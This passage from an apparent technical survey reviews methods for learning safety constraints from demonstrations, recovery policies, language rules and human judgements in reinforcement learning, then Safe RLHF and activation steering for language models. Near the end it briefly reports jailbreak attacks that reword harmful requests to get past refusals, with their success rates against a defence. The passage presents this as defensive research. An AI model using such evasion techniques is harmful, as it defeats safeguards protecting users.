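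Peng and Billard found that this threshold partly explains an earlier result, in which Anwar and colleagues compared their method with a classifier on the half-cheetah and the classifier's agent earned much less reward. In a rerun, the two learned constraints overlapped equally well with the true one. But the classifier output 0.5 wherever agent and expert behaved alike, so the agent kept accumulating cost even when it copied the expert perfectly, and the Lagrange multiplier rose without limit. When only outputs below 0.2 counted as forbidden, the multiplier stopped rising and the agent eventually earned as much as the one trained with Anwar and colleagues' method.

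Moving the threshold helps with states the expert rarely visits, but not with states it never visits, because their corrected probability is zero for any $f$. The assumption of a fixed share fails in exactly these unvisited states, and there are many of them when the set of demonstrations is small.

The second method, in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, does without the assumption. It selects only the agent's most suspicious states as forbidden examples:

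1. Run the current policy from the same starting points as the demonstrations, and keep only trajectories that earn more than the expert did. By the usual inference, each must break the constraint somewhere.
2. For every state on these trajectories, measure the distance to the nearest demonstrated state, or the average distance to the nearest two or three.
3. Label states beyond a chosen distance $d_r$ as forbidden. To avoid leaving a wide gap at the boundary, also add the state on each trajectory that is closest to those already chosen.
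4. Train a classifier on the demonstrated states and the selected states. Leave all the others out.
5. Store the selected states for later rounds, update the policy and repeat.

Suppose a shortcut passes through states that are 2, 6, 15, 20 and 5 centimetres from the nearest demonstrated state, and $d_r$ is 12 centimetres. The method labels the third and fourth states as forbidden and adds one neighbour. It leaves the rest unlabelled, so the classifier can permit them.

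Keeping old examples prevents what Peng and Billard call constraint forgetting. Once the agent has learned to avoid an obstacle, its new trajectories no longer pass through it, and a network trained only on new data may gradually stop classifying the area as forbidden. In one run of Anwar and colleagues' method, the network classified most of an obstacle as forbidden by round 18 but had lost part of it by round 26, and the agent was entering the area again by round 30.

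Peng and Billard used 4 demonstrations for a robot arm moving in a plane, 10 for one moving in three dimensions, and 30 for a task in which the learner had to infer a speed limit. These are far fewer than in most of the other experiments. In the speed-limit task, the agent broke the true constraint in 3.5% of time steps, compared with 28.1% for Anwar and colleagues' method. In the other two tasks, violations fell almost to zero.

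With 10 demonstrations, the learner was still too cautious, and about half of the space it marked as forbidden was harmless. This is probably because a state's distance from the expert's demonstrations is weak evidence that it is forbidden. An agent that strays far from the demonstrations and then passes through an obstacle visits many distant states, but only the last few are forbidden. When there are few demonstrations, more of the harmless states are far from all of them.

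The results therefore depend heavily on $d_r$, as the paper's tests showed. If it is zero, the method forbids nearly everything the expert never visited, and if it is large, the method fails to forbid real obstacles. For an arm among cups, a person can estimate how far the demonstrations stayed from the cups. For the half-cheetah, whose 18 state variables mix positions, angles and speeds, choosing $d_r$ involved rescaling the variables and guessing that about 80% of the states an unconstrained agent visits are forbidden. A user who can make that guess already knows a good deal about the constraint and has less need to learn it.

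### Imagining what the expert declined to do

Most of these methods need an environment where violations during training do no harm. Quan, Xu and Liu (2024), in *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation*, introduced ICSDICE, an offline method. It takes expert recordings and a second set of recordings from other policies, and reweights them to find visitation distributions that would earn more reward than the expert's. Behaviour that appears in those distributions but not in the expert's may be forbidden. But the second set must include forbidden behaviour, so someone must already have recorded violations.

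Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, replace that second set with imagined behaviour. Their method, Counterfactual KKT or CF-KKT, works as follows:

1. Train a network on the expert's recordings to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. Take a window of 24 consecutive steps from a recording. Add random noise to each of the expert's actions to make 64 alternative action sequences.
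3. Use the network to predict where each alternative leads, starting from the same state. Do the same for the expert's own actions.
4. Score each predicted trajectory, or rollout, by its discounted reward plus an estimate of the return still to come.
5. Keep the rollouts that score higher than the expert's, and train the constraint network to mark them as forbidden.

The score of a rollout of $H$ steps is

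$$\hat J = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h r(s_h, a_h) + \gamma^H \hat V(s_H),$$

where $\hat V$ is a network trained to predict the expert's remaining return from each state. Suppose the expert earns 15 within the window and can expect 100 afterwards, with no discounting. One alternative drives a little faster, earns 16.5 and ends in a state worth 99.8. Its total of 116.3 beats 115, so the method keeps it as evidence of a speed limit. Another alternative earns 17 but ends in a skid, in a state worth 90. Its total is 107, so the expert had a good reason to avoid it whether or not it is forbidden.

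A short lemma justifies this. Suppose the expert's trajectory is the best of all permitted ones, the predicted states are exact, and $\hat V$ equals the highest return obtainable from a state without breaking the constraint, or minus infinity if a violation has become unavoidable. Then any alternative that scores higher than the expert contains at least one forbidden step. If it did not, the agent could follow the alternative for $H$ steps and continue in the best permitted way, producing a permitted trajectory with a higher return than the expert's. This contradicts the first assumption.

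None of these assumptions holds exactly in practice. For example, the value network is trained only on the expert's states, so it has no examples of states from which a violation is unavoidable. It may assign a high value to a state in which a vehicle can no longer stop before a wall. The method would then keep the rollout and mark its steps as forbidden, although the violation comes later.

Zhang and colleagues checked the selection against the true constraints on five simulated tasks. Between 92% and 100% of the rollouts they kept contained a forbidden state, and 75% to 100% of the states in those rollouts were forbidden. On the half-cheetah, which must not go too far backwards, no rollout broke the constraint at the first step but 83% did by the last, which shows why the windows need to be long. The paper gives no violation rate for the rejected rollouts, so it is unclear how much the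 comparison with the expert contributes. Many rejected rollouts may have broken the constraint too, because the noise was large, with a standard deviation of 2 for actions limited to between −1 and 1.

### Placing the boundary

Imagined violations show which side of the boundary is forbidden, but not where the boundary lies. For that, CF-KKT uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which any smooth constrained optimum normally satisfies. Write the constraint as $c(s,a) \le 0$. Leaving out the effect of an action on later states, the conditions are

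$$\nabla r = \lambda\,\nabla c, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda\,c = 0 .$$

If an expert drives at exactly 50 although driving faster would earn more reward, something must be holding the expert back. Under the first condition, the constraint must exactly offset the incentive to drive faster. Under the last, it can do so only at its boundary, where $c = 0$, so the boundary must be at 50. The training loss penalises departures from these conditions on the expert's recordings. It treats each step separately because a version that linked the steps was numerically unstable.

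The learned constraint was less accurate when either part of the method was removed. With the imagined rollouts alone, it rejected every step in a set of recordings, although 26% to 77% of those steps were permitted. The resulting half-cheetah policy committed no violations but had a return of −3, against 2,338 for the full method. With the optimality conditions alone, the constraint was too permissive on four of the five tasks. The full method's constraint was much closer to the correct strictness but still somewhat too strict on all five. On a hopping robot, for example, it accepted 24% of the recorded steps when 45% were permitted.

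### Few demonstrations or no unsafe ones

In four simulated mazes, the forbidden region that CF-KKT learned had an average intersection over union of 0.707 with the true one, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE. To put the methods on the same scale, Zhang and colleagues counted as forbidden the 15% of each maze that each method rated most likely to be forbidden. The comparison therefore tests whether a method finds the right places, but not whether it forbids too much. A planner spent 4% to 9% of time steps in forbidden areas when it used CF-KKT's maps and 14% to 21% when it used ICSDICE's.

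The five control tasks had more state variables and different kinds of constraint. The table gives the average number of forbidden steps in an episode of 1,000:

| Task | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 87.5 | 2.8 | 96.8% |
| Ant, limit on joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 81.4% |
| Hopper, limit on foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 84.1% |
| Half-cheetah, boundary | 83.0 | 54.3 | 34.6% |
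| Walker, speed limit | 170.1 | 74.3 | 56.3% |

CF-KKT also had higher average returns on the second and third tasks, but lower returns on the others. On the half-cheetah, the difference in violations was smaller than the spread between training runs.

These tasks do not test learning from few demonstrations. Each supplied about 50,000 expert steps in 50 recordings, and each maze supplied about 30,000. With 50 recordings, the learner would miss the area described at the start of this section only once in 200 attempts. The experiments show that a learner can learn the constraint without unsafe recordings, but not that it can do so with few safe ones. Training the final policies for the control tasks used another 200,000 steps from suboptimal recordings, after removing those that the learned constraint rejected.

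A separate experiment did use a single recording per robot, but it gave the learner the form of the constraint and left only one number to find. The program trained a model of the robot's movements on the recording and then solved the optimality conditions for that number, without imagined rollouts:

| Unknown number | True value | From one recording | ICSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer, squared radius of obstacle | 0.04 | 0.0484 | not tested |
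| Quadcopter, squared radius of obstacle | 64 | 64 | not tested |
| Half-cheetah, rear boundary | −3.0 | −2.98 | −1.23 |
| Ant, rear boundary | −3.0 | −2.05 | −3.99 |

Three of the four estimates are close. For the ant, the learner forbade almost a whole unit of permitted ground. ICSDICE, which also had suboptimal recordings, erred by about as much in the more dangerous direction, permitting forbidden ground. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor ant estimate to a recording that fits the optimality conditions badly. Their program also never forbids a position that appears in the recording, so an estimate of −2.05 means that this ant never went further back than that. A robot that stays well away from a boundary gives little indication of where the boundary is. For the two rear boundaries, a comparison with the furthest point each robot reached would have been informative, because finding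 that point requires no learning.

CF-KKT also requires information about how the reward changes with each state and action. Replacing the true reward with a network trained only to predict its value raised violations on the half-cheetah from 54 to 134 steps per episode. Training the network to match the true reward's gradient as well reduced violations to 51, but that requires the true reward.

With few demonstrations, the learned model of the robot's movements would probably be the weakest part, because the method trains it only on what the expert did and then uses it to predict the results of actions the expert never took. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, by Benac, Sharma and colleagues, gets more from limited recordings by using the expert's near-optimality to infer where untried actions probably lead. This improved decisions in synthetic tests and in data on intensive-care patients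 with low blood pressure. An unknown constraint would complicate the inference, because an expert may avoid an action that would have worked well but is forbidden.

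## Learning without expert demonstrations

Even the imagined violations in CF-KKT start from an expert's recordings. Without such recordings, an agent can still learn which actions are dangerous by trying them. People can also state a rule in words or judge behaviour they did not demonstrate.

### Labelling actions by trying to recover

The one-step test that Pham and colleagues used in the maze cannot detect a mistake that causes a crash many steps later. The same paper's algorithm, CERES (Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping), looks for such mistakes by returning the agent to states it passed through before the crash and checking whether it could still avoid crashing from there.

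CERES trains one policy to pursue the task and a second, the recovery policy, only to survive for $n_s$ steps from doubtful states that the first policy has visited. The recovery policy earns 1 point for each step it survives and loses $n_s$ points if it fails. With $n_s = 8$, surviving all eight steps earns 8 points, and failing on the fifth step earns 4 − 8 = −4.

An action is permitted if the agent can survive for $n_s$ steps after it, and forbidden if it cannot. Take the crash on action 20, with $n_s = 8$. After action 11 the agent did survive eight more steps, so actions 1 to 11 are permitted. Action 20 caused the crash, so it is forbidden. The recovery policy has to settle the rest:

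| Recovery starts after | Result | New labels | Still uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no test yet) | | 1–11 permitted, 20 forbidden | 12–19 |
| Action 15 | survives | 12–15 permitted | 16–19 |
| Action 17 | crashes | 17–19 forbidden | 16 |
| Action 16 | survives | 16 permitted | none |

Three tests are enough to determine whether the agent can recover after each of the eight actions because all the actions lie on one path. If the agent can recover after action 15, it could also have recovered after action 12, by taking actions 13 to 15 again and then recovering. If it cannot recover after action 17, it cannot recover after action 18, since otherwise it could have recovered after action 17 by taking action 18 first. Testing the middle action each time roughly halves the number of uncertain actions. Testing the actions in order from action 12 would have taken six tests.

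The program trains the constraint network on the labelled actions, then uses the network's limits to correct the task policy's actions, as in the maze. At first the network has few labels to learn from and is inaccurate, so the program corrects only a random selection of actions. If the network classifies 70% of the labelled actions correctly, the program corrects each action with a probability of 70%. Pham and colleagues also had good results when they left the recovery policy uncorrected, because it then tried a wider range of actions.

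The test can label a safe action as forbidden or an unsafe one as permitted. A crash during the test may happen only because the recovery policy is still poorly trained, so CERES allows it a set number of attempts before labelling an action as forbidden. A test can also be too short. The car from the earlier braking example, travelling at 20 m/s, cannot stop within 24 metres. If it is that far from a wall, it will hit the wall after 2 seconds of full braking, which is 20 steps of a tenth of a second. An eight-step test would end before the crash and label the action that brought the car there as permitted. The designer therefore has to know roughly how long after a fatal mistake the crash can come.

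Pham and colleagues tested CERES on a small agent that had to reach a target among holes whose positions changed in every episode. In the four variants, the agent moved either by direct steps or by forces, which gave it momentum, and its task policy received either all the observations or only those about the agent and the target. The full observations included the distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions, and the constraint network always received them. They compared CERES with PPO, a standard algorithm for training policies, using the same settings and random seeds.

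The CERES paper reports that the method reached higher rewards in fewer rounds of training. According to the paper, the variants with full observations seemed hard to learn, and the clearest benefit came with reduced observations, where the constraint network could deal with obstacles while the policy handled navigation. PPO could not detect the holes when given the same reduced observations, so part of CERES's advantage came from its additional information. The results are reward curves without collision counts, so they don't show how many crashes CERES prevented.

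The method did not prevent all crashes, because it learns from them. It also needs a way to restore the environment to chosen states. A simulator can usually do this, but a real robot cannot undo a fall. Pham and colleagues suggest replaying the recorded actions from the start if the environment is controllable enough. Finally, the program must detect failure and distinguish it from other reasons for an episode to end. If the agent reached its target, the last action was permitted, but if time ran out, it is uncertain whether the last action was permitted.

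### Handing control to a recovery policy

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) also trains a task policy and a recovery policy, but its recovery policy takes control whenever danger is near. The method learns to predict danger from a set of recorded violations before the task policy begins to practise, and it does not have to restore earlier states.

The prediction comes from a safety critic, a network that estimates the discounted probability of a future violation:

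$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c(s) + \big(1-c(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big],$$

where $c(s)$ is 1 if the state breaks the constraint and 0 otherwise. Suppose $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.8$. An action that makes a collision certain in ten steps has a risk of $0.8^{10}$, or 0.11. If the collision is five steps away, the risk is 0.33. With a threshold of 0.3, the task policy would keep control in the first case, and the recovery policy, which is trained to reduce the risk, would take over in the second.

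The task policy needs to learn from these interventions. If it proposes driving into a wall and the recovery policy backs away, the program records the result as if the proposed action had caused it. The task policy then learns that heading for the wall doesn't bring it closer to its goal. When Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded the executed action instead, the agent rarely completed its task. CERES similarly trains the policy on the proposed action and the constraint network on the corrected one.

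The recorded violations came from simple hand-designed procedures. For navigation, the procedure placed the agent in various parts of the environment and steered it towards the closest obstacle. For a robot arm that had to pull a red block out from among others, it guided the gripper towards the block and added random noise nearby, so that the gripper was likely to topple something. These recordings need not show anyone completing the task. For the block task, 20,000 recorded steps were available, but 1,000 were enough for good performance. Performance was much worse without training on the recordings before practice, while freezing the critic and the recovery policy during practice did less harm.

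In six simulated environments, Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method's. Most of the other methods used the same critic, trained on the same violations, but applied it as a penalty or constraint on a single policy, so the comparison is good evidence for using two separate policies. On a real surgical research robot, which had to move its instrument to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching printed obstacles, the ratio was 3 times higher, but each method had only three runs.

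The ratio of successes to violations can hide large differences in safety. It is calculated after adding 1 to both counts to avoid dividing by zero, so 100 successes with 9 violations score 10.1, and 1,000 successes with 99 violations score 10.0. Separate counts show that Recovery RL was among the safest methods in every simulated environment, but not always the safest.

In most environments, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the critic had predicted the danger but the recovery policy could not avert it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the critic could call a human supervisor in such cases. On the block tasks, a recovery policy that planned ahead with a learned model of the environment did much better than one that reacted directly to the critic.

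### Collecting the data by unsupervised exploration

Someone still had to design the procedures that produced those violations. Quessy, Richardson and East (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, replaced those procedures with skill discovery. Their planner needs recordings of the agent reaching the goal and of it breaking the constraint to learn a "safe set" within which the agent may explore.

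The first experiment tested how many recordings from hand-written controllers the planner needed. In the simplest task, an agent had to move around a block to reach a goal. With fewer than 125 recordings, it never learned to do so. Because it kept failing, each update shrank the safe set, until the planner predicted that every move would be unsafe and the agent stayed where it started.

The remedy, called optimistic forgetting, checks the return every 25 episodes and discards those episodes if the return was too low, so that the safe set can still extend towards the goal. With this change, 25 recordings were enough for the simplest task. A version in which the agent controlled its acceleration had failed with any number of recordings, but worked with 125 after the change. Because the rule applies whatever caused the low return, it can also discard new evidence of collisions.

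For the unsupervised version, a program trained four skills for 4 million steps. It identified skills that reached the goal and used one of them to make 100 recordings. It then ran all four from random starting points and kept 100 recordings in which they hit the block. An agent trained on these recordings took longer to learn to reach the goal than one trained on recordings from the hand-written controller, partly because the discovered skill did not stop at the goal. But after 50 episodes of practice, the first agent had a larger safe set, which Quessy and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of its data.

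The exploration was only partly unsupervised. The reward for discovering skills included the distance to the goal, and the authors had to add a bonus for reaching the goal and a penalty for hitting the block, because the agent otherwise got stuck at the block. They therefore had to know the constraint and set a penalty for it, which using examples was meant to avoid. The agent also had no protection during the 4 million steps of exploration. The authors tried this version only on the simplest task, where training with 16 or 64 skills took too long, and they expect harder tasks to require more skills.

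### Why failures are not enough

It may seem unnecessary to record successes if the agent only has to avoid failure. Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that had to travel to a target area without falling while random disturbances changed its velocity. Their method estimates the probability $V(x)$ that a given policy will reach the target from state $x$ before it fails. It trains a network on these values:

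$$V(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \text{ is a failure,}\\ 1 & \text{if } x \text{ is in the target area,}\\ V(x') & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $x'$ is the next state.

In one experiment, they removed the second line. The network then had to output 0 for a fall and, for every other state, the same value as for the next state. Suppose the robot hops safely from state A to B to C. The training data imply that these three states have equal values, but don't determine whether that value is 0 or 1. A network that outputs 0 for every state fits all the data perfectly.

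The researchers determined the true status of each test state by running the policy from it 4,000 times, and counted the state as safe if the probability of success was at least 99%. The failure-only network classified every state as unsafe, which was correct for 74.6% of the states and wrong for 23.6%. The true status of the rest was unclear. Despite this accuracy, a robot that relied on the network would never be allowed to move. With the target restored, the network hardly ever mistook a safe state for an unsafe one.

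Discounting also resolves the ambiguity. For a robot that hops safely for ever with a constant estimated risk, the equation for Recovery RL's critic becomes $Q = \gamma_{\text{risk}}\,Q$. If the discount factor is below 1, the only solution is a risk of zero. But the result is no longer a true probability of failure. Thananjeyan and colleagues also found that if the discount factor was too high, the estimated risk spread so far from the obstacles that safe and unsafe states became hard to distinguish. CERES avoids the ambiguity in a third way, since every successful recovery supplies permitted examples.

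With both kinds of outcome, the estimate can serve as a filter. Fontanari and colleagues let a fast policy control the robot and switched to a more cautious one whenever the predicted probability of success fell below 99%. The robot then completed a 6-metre run in an average of 97.2 out of 100 trials, compared with 90.8 without the filter. The success rate was still below 99%, probably because the fast policy led the robot into states unlike those in the training data. People still have to supply the cautious policy, a simulator, and tests for whether the robot has failed or reached the target.

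### Stating the rule in ordinary language

A person who cannot demonstrate a task may still be able to say what the agent must not do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduces HazardWorld, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can follow rules written in natural language. The rules are of three kinds. A budgetary rule limits how often something may happen, such as stepping on lava at most five times. A relational rule sets a distance, such as staying more than two steps away from water. A sequential rule applies only after a given event, such as not walking on water after walking on grass. Online workers wrote 984 sentences expressing these rules for a grid world and 2,381 for a simulated robot.

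The agent, POLCO, has two parts. A constraint interpreter takes as input the sentence and the 7-by-7 patch of grid around the agent. It marks each cell as forbidden or not, and estimates how many violations the sentence allows. For sequential rules, it also keeps a record of what the agent has already visited. A policy network then chooses an action from the observation, the marked cells and the number of violations still allowed. Because the marks are separate from the policy, adding the marks for two rules together imposes both at once.

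Training has two stages. First, a policy acts at random and breaks rules, and the interpreter learns from these violations and the true cost function for each sentence. Then the policy learns to collect objects, and its only information about cost comes from the interpreter's predictions. In the final test, the agent receives new sentences and a new task, but no true costs. In the grid world, for example, picking up a key earned 3 points in training and lost 3 in the test.

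The main competitor fed the sentence and the observation into a single network. POLCO earned up to 11 times as much reward as the competing methods and reduced violations by a factor of up to 1.8. Yang and colleagues still describe the benchmark as far from solved, especially for tasks that need memory or planning. The test sentences were new but expressed the same kinds of rules as the training sentences. A user can therefore state a familiar kind of rule without writing a formula, but only because someone wrote formulas for the training rules. A new kind of rule would require new formulas and more violations.

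Later methods use language models that developers have already trained on large amounts of text. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) uses them to interpret the written constraints and predict costs, so it does not need the true cost function and can handle more complicated wording. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), a language model writes the cost function as a short program. The user describes the constraint and the meaning of the agent's observations, and the method prompts the model for a slightly conservative function that also counts near-violations as unsafe. This helps when the recordings contain few violations, but the user has to understand the observations and describe them correctly.

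A driving experiment shows why these methods cannot be judged by cost alone. In common driving simulators, the cost stays at zero until there is a collision. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) adds signals from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to training with a Lagrange multiplier. In the hardest traffic setting, the share of catastrophic outcomes fell from 31.6% to 19.4%. But none of the policies completed the route, and the cost fell largely because the car travelled less far.

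### Judging clips and giving reasons

People can also compare recordings of the agent's behaviour, as in HaSD, but someone or something has to produce the unsafe recordings for them to judge. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, let a person produce them in a learned simulator, where a crash does no damage. Their method, DROPJ, has four steps:

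1. Train a world model, a network that predicts the next camera image from past images and actions, on old recordings that need no rewards.
2. Let a person control the agent inside the world model for a few minutes and deliberately visit unsafe states.
3. Show the person pairs of short clips from this session. The person says whether each clip is safe and, only if both are, which is better. Train a reward model on the answers.
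4. Let the agent plan its actions by trying out many sequences in the world model and choosing the one with the highest predicted reward.

The answers about safety are the "justifications". They change how strongly the reward model separates two clips. If one clip is safe and the other is not, the safe one gets a label of 1. If both are safe and the person prefers one for another reason, such as speed, it gets a label of 0.75. The reward model predicts preferences with the same formula as HaSD, and its loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the label $\mu$. The difference between the clips' total rewards should then be

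$$R_1 - R_2 = \log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} .$$

For a label of 0.75, training moves the difference between the two clips' scores towards 1.1. For a label of 1, the difference has no upper limit, so training keeps increasing the gap between the scores of safe and unsafe clips. Kazantzidis and colleagues present the priority of safety as a theorem, but their argument shows only that the safety answers influence training more strongly. It does not establish a limit on how often the agent will break a rule.

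In tests on a racing game in which the car should stay off the grass, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent spent about 50,000 steps on the grass while it learned, whereas DROPJ spent none because all its training took place inside the world model. The person played for 5 minutes and then answered 500 queries in about 66 minutes. Giving reasons added less than a second per query. The car drove on the grass significantly less than one trained on preferences alone. It also braked more in bends, and its return was significantly lower than that of a version in which the person could call two clips equally good.

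Having a person play also saved time. ReQueST, an earlier method that generates informative clips by optimisation, took over three minutes to generate each 50-step clip. Its best model required 75 clips, or about four hours of waiting.

With several hazards, different weights can express different priorities. In a version with potholes and other cars, the authors kept the label for driving on grass at 1 and lowered the labels for potholes and collisions to 0.98. The car then almost never left the road but hit more obstacles. By the formula above, a label of 1 corresponds to an unlimited difference and a label of 0.98 to a difference of only 3.9, which may explain why such a small change mattered. The hazards also interacted. When the label for collisions was much lower, the car hit other cars more often, and these collisions pushed it into potholes.

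The method tolerates mistakes about style much better than mistakes about safety. With 60% of the answers corrupted on pairs in which both clips were safe, the car still stayed almost entirely off the grass. Corrupting answers on pairs with an unsafe clip made performance break down once more than 15% were wrong. A second person who labelled the same clips disagreed with the first on about 2% of the safety-related pairs and 23% of the others, not counting skipped queries. The car trained on the second person's answers earned a similar return and never touched the grass in the test.

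DROPJ needs no expert demonstrations, but it does need recorded behaviour to train its world model. The authors recorded 600 games in which they mostly drove safely and sometimes broke the rules on purpose. With only 25 games, the car still drove fairly well, but with 10 it could barely drive. The recordings have to include some unsafe behaviour, since a world model trained without examples of a car on grass cannot predict what happens there. For real machines, the authors suggest using past failures or staged ones, such as a robot dropping plastic cups instead of porcelain. For a disaster that nobody can stage, such as driving off a cliff, they would treat states close to the edge as unsafe, which requires a person to decide in advance what distance counts as too close.

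## Permitted and forbidden examples in language models

Developers also train language models on people's judgements of behaviour, which in this case is text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Chen and colleagues describe this as a constrained Markov decision process, in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probability for each possible token. Adding a given token to a given text always leads to the same new state, whereas the same movement on a slippery floor can have different results. Many methods simplify further by treating the prompt as the state and the whole answer as one action.

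For a language model, a demonstration is an answer to a prompt, and a safety label marks it as permitted or forbidden. Many datasets instead contain pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. As with robots, a rejected answer may be forbidden or merely poor. The safety constraint is usually a limit on a learned measure of harm.

### Separate judgements of help and harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then trains the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from its original behaviour. But a detailed answer to a dangerous request can be both more helpful and more harmful than a refusal, so a single ranking mixes helpfulness with harmlessness. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators judge the two separately. Annotators labelled an answer safe only if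 it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then ranked the answers to each prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model $C$ learns from the harm rankings and the safety labels. For a pair in which answer $y_1$ is more harmful than $y_2$, its loss is

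$$-\log \sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_1 C(y_1)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_2 C(y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $s$ is 1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The first term gives the more harmful answer a higher cost. The other two push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it. The language model then maximises reward subject to a limit on average cost, and a Lagrange multiplier sets the balance.

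Dai and colleagues trained the model Alpaca-7B in three rounds. From the second round, they also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training data. The share of answers to the test prompts that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human evaluators also found the final model more helpful. In a first-round comparison judged by GPT-4, the multiplier balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any of seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100.

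Ideally every answer would have a cost of at most zero, but that was too difficult to enforce, so the method limits the average instead. Harmless answers have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 have an average cost of zero.

### Disputes over the cost model and the limit

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness by constraining the whole distribution of harm scores. The new model may not exceed any level of harm more often than a reference model does. If the reference model's answers never score above 5, a model that sometimes gives an answer scoring 9 fails, whatever its average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) keeps a limit on harm but requires the trained model to meet it with high probability,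 which Safe RLHF does not guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against harm while the model generates text.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, found that the Safe RLHF cost model gave high costs to alarming words, even in a refusal that called the request dangerous and unethical. It classified only 94 of 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF model as safe. Their own cost model, trained only on labels of safe and unsafe answers, classified 786 as safe. Human reviewers agreed on 714 of these and judged the other 72 unsafe, while the older model had passed 8 unsafe answers. Dai and colleagues had measured the older model's accuracy at 85% to 96% on their own test data, so it may have had trouble mainly with unfamiliar prompts.

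Pandit and colleagues also argue that the rankings overwhelm the labels, because five answers to a prompt have only five labels but form ten pairs. This assumes that each label enters the loss once. In the formula above, two labels enter with every pair, which is enough to keep the cost of every safe answer below zero if the scores can adjust freely. The measured errors are therefore stronger evidence against the cost model than the counting argument is.

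Their second change replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty on the amount by which the average cost $J_C$ exceeds the limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi \; J_R - \lambda \max(0,\, J_C - d),$$

where $J_R$ is the average reward. In the robot example from the first section, no fixed penalty on the whole cost could single out the best policy, which was to dash in one run out of three. A penalty on the excess can. With any weight above 0.9, dashing more often than that costs more than it earns. Pandit and colleagues criticise the multiplier because it guarantees safety only on average, but their own penalty also applies to an average.

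Human judges compared the resulting model with a Safe RLHF model on 1,172 prompts. With each tie counted as half a win, the resulting model won 59% of the comparisons for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness. The two models were trained with different cost models and different penalties, so the comparison does not show how much each change contributed.

### Linear limits inside the model

Safe RLHF changes the model's weights. The method of Chen and colleagues leaves them alone and constrains the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. The limits have the same form as Pham and colleagues' limits on physical actions:

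$$\varphi_k^\top f(h) \le \xi_k \qquad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, K,$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, $f$ turns them into learned features, and $\varphi_k$ and $\xi_k$ define the $k$-th limit. Training uses text labelled safe or unsafe. When the model is about to write a token and its activations break a limit, the program looks for the smallest change to $h$ that satisfies all the limits, and the model continues from the changed activations.

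The convex hull of Lindner and colleagues inspired this design, but computing a hull in thousands of dimensions is infeasible. Chen and colleagues train a classifier instead, so their method lacks the hull's safety guarantee.

Tests of the method used nine kinds of attack, most of which reword or extend a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. For each model, the training data came from the three most effective attacks. The attacks' average success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama2-7B, from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral-8B and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2-1.5B. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, changed by at most 0.1 percentage points.

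MMLU questions rarely trigger the limits, so this score barely measures the quality of the steered answers. On Ministral-8B, steering under attack often produced incoherent text, which probably counted as a successful defence. Ordinary neural networks that classified the examples about as well or better gave weaker protection, so accurate classification was not enough for good steering.

The limits specialised, although the training data did not name any type of harm. One reacted mainly to bullying and another to kidnapping. Adding limits improved protection up to about 20 or 30. On a model with 9 billion parameters, Uehara and colleagues found that two limits per category were best in 12 of 14 categories, with an accuracy of 95% to 99% in nearly all of them. However, they tested only classification, without attacks or steering.

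### When rejecting one answer promotes a worse one

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi(y^-)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss depends on how likely the two answers are relative to each other, and it is indifferent to what happens to every other answer. The methods that match good recordings and avoid bad ones, by contrast, also compare each action with an archive.

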